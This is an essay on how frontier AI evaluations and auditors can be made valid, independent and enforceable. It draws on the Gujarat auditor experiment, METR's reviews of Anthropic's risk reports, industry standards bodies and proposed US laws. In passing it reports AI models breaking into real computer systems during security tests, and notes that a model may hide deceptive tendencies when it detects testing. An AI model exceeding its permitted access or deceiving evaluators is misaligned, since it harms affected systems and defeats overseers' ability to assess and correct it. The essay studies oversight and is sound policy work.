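Economists call it "lock-in" when people keep using an inferior technology because switching costs too much. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example. Designers in the 1870s arranged the keys partly to stop the type bars from jamming. Typists then learned the layout because offices had those machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. Better machines later solved the jamming problem, but the layout stayed. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s which suggested that August Dvorak's rival layout was so much faster that retraining typists would pay for itself within ten days.

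An AI test could become entrenched in a similar way. Evaluators would build software for it, auditors would learn to use it, and companies would tune their models to it. Replacing it would waste some of that work and make new results harder to compare with old ones.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed David's history. They argued that the Navy's study was badly controlled and that Dvorak, who had a financial interest in his keyboard, had probably been involved in it. In a 1956 government experiment, typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of training to regain their old speed, and then improved more slowly than colleagues who practised on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that a clearly inferior standard should not last, because if an alternative is much better, somebody can usually profit by helping people switch.

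Experience with coding tests so far supports Liebowitz and Margolis, because OpenAI gave up on two leading tests in less than five months. But their argument depends on someone gaining from the better standard, and an AI company may gain nothing from a safety test that exposes more of its model's faults. A law can also keep a poor test in use after its faults are well known. Europe's old laboratory test for cars' carbon dioxide emissions, for example, stayed in force for years while its results drifted further from emissions on the road. The danger of lock-in seems much greater when a legislature writes a test into law than when evaluators agree to use it.

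### Standardising the method

A standard can specify what evaluators report, what access they get and how they check their own work, without naming a test or setting a score. STREAM and the International Network's best-practice document mostly take this approach. Such rules should last longer than ones that name tests or set scores, because readers still need the same kinds of information as they did in 2024, such as how many times an evaluator ran a test.

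Seah and colleagues recommend several practices that could become such rules. Evaluators should try different settings on a few tasks before the full test, set a computing budget large enough that increasing it would no longer help, and check that a model could actually complete every task. The network's earlier pilot exercise also gives some support to reporting rules. Its members used two software platforms, and NIST found that documenting their methods let them compare approaches and discuss how the differences affected the results.

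Rules on access could keep up with the technology automatically. Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the company's own testers had, unless the company can show that the evaluators do not need it. This requirement would become stricter as companies improved their internal testing. But a company that barely examined its own model would have to give outsiders very little access, so the rule would also need a fixed minimum like the one Apollo proposes.

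*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts problems into three groups that help show what is ready for a standard: those on which experts lack a scientific consensus, those where AI does not fit established ways of managing risk, and those where people agree on what to do but do not do it well. A standard could help most with the third group, which probably includes the failure to report the number of attempts. Measuring a model's tendency to deceive belongs in the first group, where agreeing on a definition would not solve the scientific problem.

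The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has chosen a gradual approach. In September 2026 the British prime minister committed the country to work towards principles and standards for the most capable AI systems. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, sets out a plan to develop best practice with companies and others, which could later inform formal technical standards. AISI is not trying to impose requirements on developers. It thinks rapid progress has outpaced several risk management practices, especially because risks now appear while companies are still developing a model.

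Others are moving in a similar direction. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for public comments on draft advice about measuring uplift, or how much a model improves a person's ability to do something. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents.

The boiler code developed in roughly this order. Engineers wrote it, and states then made it law. But those engineers could already measure pressure, and the rules were ready to enforce when states adopted them. AISI says only that its best practice could inform standards. Until it does, developers can follow the parts they like and ignore the rest.

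### When a well-documented test is still wrong

Careful reporting does not make a flawed test valid. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes new results that the maintainers of SWE-bench published days before OpenAI abandoned the Verified version. The maintainers ran the models themselves, used the same software for each and made their prompts public, so readers could compare the scores without relying on the models' developers. But the results still came from SWE-bench Verified, with its faulty checks and leaked answers. The consistent methods made the scores comparable, but did not make them a reliable measure of programming ability. Readers might even trust such scores too much because the methods look careful.

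Openness did help people find the faults. OpenAI's reviewers could compare each problem with its checks and the original solution because all three were public. But publication also let the answers into models' training data. Although a private test would leak less, outsiders could not have discovered that it required a function name nobody had mentioned. Independent reviewers with confidential access could find such errors without publishing the answers.

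A standard for methods can also require some evidence of validity. Evaluators could read a sample of passes and failures to see whether the score reflects the ability being tested, look for signs that the model has seen the answers, and say in advance what evidence would show that the test was wrong. This work is labour-intensive. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems in OpenAI's first audit, and five reviewed each of the 286 tasks that software had flagged in the second. OpenAI says AI models now make faults in tests easier to find, but someone who knows the subject still has to decide whether a check is unfair or a failure is real.

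None of this determines what score is acceptable. If governments wait for the science to settle before setting limits, developers will keep releasing models under limits they set themselves. A provisional limit that a regulator can change quickly may be better than none for an ability that evaluators can test fairly well, such as breaking into a practice network. A numerical limit on a tendency to deceive would mostly give a false impression of precision, because a model may hide that tendency when it detects that it is being tested.

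## How can auditors be kept independent and competent?

Even a valid test is of little use if the person running it has a reason to misreport the result. The best evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from a study in Gujarat, India, where researchers changed how the auditors of polluting factories were hired and paid.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring a yearly audit of plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant chose and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

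Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that its review of them was mostly a formality.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, for two years:

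1. The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

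Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit 29% of the time. Many of their readings fell just below the limit, perhaps because they thought this would attract little attention. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. These plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as disconnecting a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

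Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. These firms knew how to measure pollution but misreported it when the plant paid them, so the improvement did not depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the treated plants got all four together. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the changes depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no re-checks can keep the extra money without auditing more carefully. Even with re-checks, a reputation for leniency still brings in work if plants choose their auditors. And random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. Non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped on its own in the second year.

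### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Two of the changes would be fairly easy to copy in AI. Developers could pay into a common fund instead of paying evaluators directly, and a second team could repeat a random sample of each evaluator's tests. If Birch's evaluator ran 100 tests and falsified ten of the results, a second team that repeated 20 tests chosen at random would have about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the falsified ones.

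But rechecking a false result may not expose it. Two teams in Gujarat could measure the same chimney with the same equipment, but a model's answers vary between runs, so an honest result may not repeat exactly. Two evaluators could also agree closely on a score that measures the wrong thing, and an accuracy bonus would reward them both.

Random assignment would be harder for AI audits than it was in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year, most of which could do much the same job. Few organisations can test frontier models, and they specialise, so a random draw might send biologists to assess a company's computer security. The Gujarat regulator's power to punish industrial plants probably mattered as well. An honest report on an AI model may not change a developer's behaviour if nobody can act on it.

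### What makes auditors report more problems

Factory audits for international brands give weaker evidence, but on a much larger scale. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, when someone on the team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when the team was all male.

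Nobody assigned these auditors at random or re-checked their findings, so a team that reported more violations may have been more thorough or merely stricter about trivial ones. Still, the result on payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment, and the result on training suggests that independence isn't enough. The finding on repeat visits raises a problem for AI evaluation, because an evaluator who returns to the same developer will understand its systems better but may become less willing to criticise people they know.

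Another remedy, tried in accounting, is to inspect the auditors. In 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that decides who may audit listed companies, inspects samples of auditors' work, and investigates and fines auditors. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, however. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

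Inspections seem to improve audits. Some foreign governments did not let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared these firms with foreign firms that the PCAOB could inspect. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that refused inspections may differ from the others in other ways, and auditors who give more warnings are not always more accurate. But this comparison is better evidence than the number of faults inspectors find, which can rise when inspectors look harder.

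Inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the US Securities and Exchange Commission $50 million, partly because senior staff had used leaked information about which KPMG audits the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect, and had revised some of the files. The leaks came from people who had moved from the board to KPMG or wanted a job there.

### An auditor of AI auditors

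Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialities. To protect independence, they recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for anyone who moves between an AI company and an audit firm. They say alternatives to payment by the audited company urgently need to be explored.

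Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already evaluate AI or might audit it, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they could gain from a requirement for audits. But a body that audits the auditors could also put some of these organisations out of business. That body would be hard to staff, because its inspectors would need to understand frontier AI and it would have to recruit them from the same small group of people as the auditors and the AI companies.

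The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to tell readers how much an audit left the auditor to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with limited non-public information | Much of what the company says and supplies |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less of what the company says |
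| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions, but still that the company is not seriously deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out deception that would materially affect the findings | Very little |

Brundage and colleagues call for research and early trials to make the top two levels feasible. AAL-4 is very hard because Birch's auditor would have to establish that Birch's logs are complete, that the model in the test is the one Birch uses, and that Birch isn't secretly training another one. The auditor would also have to avoid creating a new way for Birch's secrets to leak. One proposal is to have an AI system summarise material too sensitive for the auditor to see, but the auditor would then have to know that the summary was accurate.

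An audit at any level can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes its model or the software around it. They want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

### What withheld material told METR

METR's work on Anthropic shows what an outsider can learn from non-public evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, with some material removed, and METR read the internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the part on whether models might pursue goals that Anthropic did not intend. The reviewers relied solely on the internal report, so they had to take much of the underlying evidence on trust.

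Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. But they thought it was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

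The section on automated research gave METR a similar reason to be less reassured. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said that this was probably too high, but that a figure above two was also plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

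In both reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion but was less confident in the argument for it. The argument matters for planning ahead because the reason one model is safe affects whether the next one will be. Safeguards that work on one model might also work on a more capable one, but if a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, its successor may not be safe.

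The reviews also suggest that a developer's formal powers are a poor guide to how much the public will see. Anthropic could have vetoed the misalignment review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. But Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had seen far more for that assessment, including test scores for unreleased models. Evaluators who see more of a company's confidential information may be able to show the public less. METR said that readers of the November assessment had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

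Anthropic has since loosened some of its terms. In October it gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

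### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that outsiders' access to AI companies produces useful results. An evaluator who works inside a company may learn a lot about what employees believe without finding out whether they are right. For example, Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

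EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature given the state of the science. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgements, and wants the evidence to be public.

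If developers published more of the evidence, many more people could check it, including people with no ties to the company or its evaluators. Publishing it would also expose the commercial and security details that companies most want to protect. Until developers publish more, outsiders must often rely on either an evaluator's partly hidden judgement or the developer's own.

Access can also help before an evaluator has looked at anything, because a company that knows an outsider will read its records has a good reason to read them first. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff gathering material for METR then found a set of records the search had missed, which contained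 a fourth incident. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

### Too few people

Checking even one developer takes more people than evaluators can easily supply. According to Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), METR told the press that it had about 35 employees. Anthropic has thousands. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team behind the November assessment was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks. A team of that size can investigate a few important questions, but it can't monitor a whole company.

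It is also unclear who counts as qualified, and the White House accord under which developers promised to use independent evaluators does not specify this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should have expertise in how tests of frontier models go wrong and should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

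Large firms could ease the staff shortage, but they bring other conflicts of interest. Accenture, for example, announced a multi-year business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter would exclude evaluators that do other significant business with the developer. Specialist non-profits usually have fewer commercial ties, but their ties are more often personal.

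### Friends, donors and future access

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives see existing evaluators as too close to the companies. Critics also point to the evaluators' links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on the dangers of AI. One lead investigator of an incident involving OpenAI's models is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation.

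Gyges argues that METR's staff would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if they followed the independence rules for accountants. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models, which Gyges says is worth millions of dollars. Gyges also describes a less direct link through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded both the organisation that METR grew out of and a RAND programme that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the donors always meant this money for METR, but admits having no proof.

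Bak-Coleman finds the same kinds of gaps in AEF-1. In his view, it deals poorly with ties to family, friends and colleagues, lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage. The last problem may be the hardest to solve. Gujarat's auditors depended on plants for their next fee, but an AI evaluator that takes no fee still needs the developer's permission for its next assessment, so a central fund would not remove this dependence.

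Evaluators have answered some of these criticisms. METR relies on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and refuses gifts made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments. A spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined OpenAI's board only after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and people who have worked at a frontier developer are well placed to judge its models.

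METR's published findings are stronger evidence of its independence than its policies are. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered an earlier report from February 2026, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. METR's review of the August report was also critical, and Anthropic continued to give METR access. This is some evidence that METR can criticise a developer without losing access. It doesn't show whether friendship or fear of exclusion softened other judgements, and a developer might react differently to a finding that threatened a major release.

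Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes a different position on money, arguing that evaluators deserve fair pay for their work. Apollo accepts market-rate fees from the companies it assesses, which makes it less reliant on a few donors. It refuses any fee that depends on the result, and staff with a conflict of interest withdraw. But an evaluator paid a fixed fee still wants the next contract. The Gujarat experiment removed that incentive by taking the choice of auditor away from the plants.

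### The security cost of deep access

Every evaluator with access to a company's secrets gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a part of them that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator of 35 people will struggle to match the defences of the companies it assesses, especially against a government's hackers.

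Evaluators can reduce this risk by limiting who sees confidential information. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a code name. Brundage and colleagues suggest that some members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic gave METR's staff company equipment and a place to work, so less confidential information needs to leave the company.

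These precautions make the evaluators' work harder to check. A colleague who doesn't know which model the team is testing can't easily spot a mistake in its analysis, and an outside team can't repeat a test that runs only on the developer's computers. Gujarat's re-checkers went back to the plant and took another reading, but re-checking an embedded evaluator's work would require a second team with the same clearance, and the developer would have to give that team access.

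## Who should write and enforce the standards?

Outsiders can check a frontier developer only if it gives them access voluntarily or someone has the power to require it. That power could belong to the industry, formal standards bodies, a government regulator or government-licensed private firms.

| Arrangement | Who writes the standards | Who checks compliance | What a company risks by refusing |
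|---|---|---|---|
| Industry self-regulation | A body that AI companies fund | The body, or auditors it approves | Bad publicity, or more if a law backs the body |
| Formal standards bodies | Committees of experts, many of them from companies | The company itself or a certifier | Going without a certificate, or having to prove legal compliance another way |
| Government regulator | Officials acting under a law | Officials or assessors they appoint | Fines or a blocked release |
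| Licensed verifiers | The government sets goals, and private firms design the tests | Those firms | Losing legal protection, or the right to sell if the scheme is compulsory |

### A regulator that the industry pays for

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, set out the best-known plan for self-regulation in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026. He wants the United States to create a standards body that would work roughly as follows:

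1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", and its developer as a "Frontier Lab".
2. The developer shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
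4. Once the tests have proved effective, frontier models have to pass them before anyone can deploy them in the US market.

The last step would require a model to achieve a certain result before release, a requirement that AEF-1, STREAM and the other texts on AI testing lack. Hassabis does not propose what that result should be. Read literally, the time limit of "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer could comply by sharing its model two days before release.

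The best argument for this arrangement is that the industry has the people and the computers. A well-funded body could hire experts whom a government department could not afford, and it could replace an outdated test faster than a legislature could. Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter at first, and wants the body eventually to write its own secret tests.

The main objection is that AI companies would provide most of the money. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, compares this with credit rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the bonds they rated and lost much of the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes letting companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for the process that defines "safe" and "tested".

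### How a federal agency supervises FINRA

Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that oversees American brokerage firms. The firms pay for FINRA, but those that deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA in turn. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and it inspects FINRA's work and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA's board must also have more public members than industry ones. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that this may not be enough, because public members can develop their own conflicts of interest.

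An AI body would need a similar legal basis to have similar force. According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency expressly allowed by law to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. That may be why the SEC would supervise the AI body too, as Bloomberg reported in July. But an agency that specialises in securities would need a lot of help to judge a test of virology.

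The plan for federal oversight then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. OpenAI had confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body like the one Hassabis proposed (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

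The proposed body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan cites reports that its standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors, but nobody has set out its enforcement powers.

Under these plans, the Authority would be funded like FINRA but would not be supervised like it. A member that disliked a rule could leave and keep selling its models. The founders could also weaken a rule that was about to delay one of their own releases, and no agency would have to approve the change.

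A purely private body might find it legally risky to be strict. Hassabis wants his standards body to be able to coordinate a slowdown if the danger becomes serious enough. But competitors who agree to hold back products may break US competition law, and a private body gives them much less protection than a law authorising the agreement would.

There is still a case for starting with a private body, because a working set of AI tests would give lawmakers something definite to put into law, as the boiler code did. The danger is that Congress treats the private body as a reason to do nothing.

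### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. The company has internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. It should also ensure that its models do not hack into other systems.
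2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The third layer is the audit requirement, which covers the company's own controls. Suppose Birch's only control against hacking is an alarm that sounds when a model contacts a government website. An auditor could test the alarm, find that it works every time and give Birch a good report, even though the model could still break into a hospital's network unnoticed. A careful auditor would point this out, but the accord does not clearly make it the auditor's task to judge whether the controls are strict enough.

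Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality, as Alder and Birch did. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule that required them, but the gaps already matter. Anthropic is working with Accenture, its business partner, and the accord's reported terms don't settle whether that is acceptable.

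The accord creates no new legal duties. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. They add that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. The text leaves room for a later law, as it states that turning the four steps into binding rules "may make sense" in time.

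The people involved in the accord disagree about how much it achieves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026) interprets this as treating the work as finished, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

A public promise can have some force even without a new law. A board committee that has received a bad audit report cannot easily claim later that it knew nothing. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers about their practices, so a company that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it would take some risk. But breaches are harder to prove when the promise is vague.

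### Committees that write formal standards

Formal standards bodies work more slowly but allow wider participation. National standards organisations send experts to a committee, which circulates drafts, answers comments and tries to reach consensus before the members vote. Certifiers and accreditation bodies already know how to work with the resulting standards, and a company can use one certificate in many countries.

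The main international management standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. Like ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, it sets requirements for how an organisation manages its work. The organisation has to adopt an AI policy, assess its risks and the effects of its systems on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists possible controls, and the organisation has to explain which it has left out and why. A certifier can check that the organisation has done this, but the standard does not set a level of safety for any model.

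Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certificate. It later disclosed the break-ins by its models during security tests. The certificate may still have been correct, because a company can have a sound system for managing risk and make a bad mistake. But it was not evidence that the models would stay inside their tests.

Some standards have a much stronger role in Europe. The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. If a company follows a European standard that the European Commission has formally accepted, the law presumes that the company meets the corresponding requirement. Companies may show compliance in another way, but most will probably follow the standard because it is safer, so the details the standards committee chooses will often work like law.

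ISO/IEC 42001 does not fit this role well, because it helps an organisation pursue its own objectives, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission therefore asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write new standards, originally by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in October 2025 they decided to save time by letting some drafts skip the final vote. A month later the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems until the standards were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest for most uses.

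The delay shows the main practical weakness of this arrangement. Skipping a vote to shorten the delay removes one of the stages that are supposed to make a standard legitimate.

A deeper criticism is that the committees decide questions that are not just technical. How long to keep a system's logs is largely a technical matter, but how many more errors a hiring tool may make with disabled applicants than with others is a question about discrimination that engineering cannot settle. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rule-making would happen in these private bodies, which have little experience of fundamental rights and over which the European Parliament has no veto.

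Defenders can reply that elected lawmakers wrote the requirements and that the Commission reviews each standard before accepting it. A committee can also avoid the hardest questions by prescribing a procedure, such as requiring the company to measure the tool's errors for each group and justify any difference. But then the company decides how much discrimination is tolerable, much as Facebook decided what "frequently" meant under the Digital Services Act.

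### A government regulator

Only a government can force a company to open its records or keep a model off the market, and voters can remove a government that does this badly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that fears about hacking had pushed US officials into improvised regulation twice that summer, over models from Anthropic and then OpenAI. If officials are going to intervene anyway, written rules would at least tell companies what to expect.

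As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes what they share. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would require:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
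- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast models' abilities grow.

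Schiff's approach is the closest to aircraft certification and has the same weakness. The Federal Aviation Administration also had the power to refuse approval, but it left most of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing. A regulator that had to approve every advanced model would face similar pressure to rely on the developers' own tests.

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act can work even when no regulator has foreseen the problem. A developer that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to look for dangers that no standard mentions, as boiler insurers did. The rule will help less if a catastrophe is too large for the company to pay for, or if nobody can trace the harm to a model.

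The usual objection to government regulation, that it is too slow, applies here. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is longer than the mathematics test FrontierMath Tier 4 remained useful. Even a law in force may achieve little if the responsible department barely looks for violations, as New York City found with hiring tools. A regulator in the Commerce Department would also be open to political pressure, because it would ultimately answer to the president. On the day of the accord, Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI.

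### Licensed private verifiers

A fourth approach, which Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called a regulatory market, tries to combine public authority with private expertise. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a very low chance that a model helps someone make a weapon. It licenses several private firms to work out how to test for those outcomes, and AI companies must buy this service from one of them. The firms compete for customers, and the government withdraws the licence of any firm that fails to achieve the outcomes.

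Fathom, the non-profit that interviewed evaluators about their trade, promotes a voluntary version that uses what it calls independent verification organisations and offers legal protection in return for taking part. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, took a similar approach. In its early form, the bill would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage.

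Competition between verifiers could work well, because nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model. One verifier might study a model's internal states while another samples its behaviour in ordinary use, and a government could compare their results before settling on a method. Verifiers could also change their tests without waiting for a new law.

Private evaluators might compete to be lenient just as easily as to be rigorous. X replaced a critical auditor after one round of audits under the Digital Services Act, and PIP, the breast implant maker, chose its own certifier from private firms that governments had designated.

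A simple calculation shows what the licence has to do. If a verifier gains *g* by going easy on a client, loses *L* if the government finds out and withdraws its licence, and has a probability *p* of being found out, leniency pays when

*g* > *p* × *L*

Suppose Birch offers a lenient verifier $5 million of extra work, and losing its licence would cost the verifier $40 million. (Both figures are invented.) On average, the verifier profits from leniency if the chance of discovery is below one in eight. The government can raise that chance by re-checking a random sample of the verifier's work, as the researchers did in Gujarat. But if only three firms can do the job, the government may hesitate to put one out of business. A verifier that knows this could expect to profit from leniency even if the chance of discovery is above one in eight.

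Leniency does more harm when a certificate gives legal protection. Someone injured by a certified model would have to overcome the certificate in court, and judges might defer to it, as they have often deferred to employers' anti-discrimination policies.

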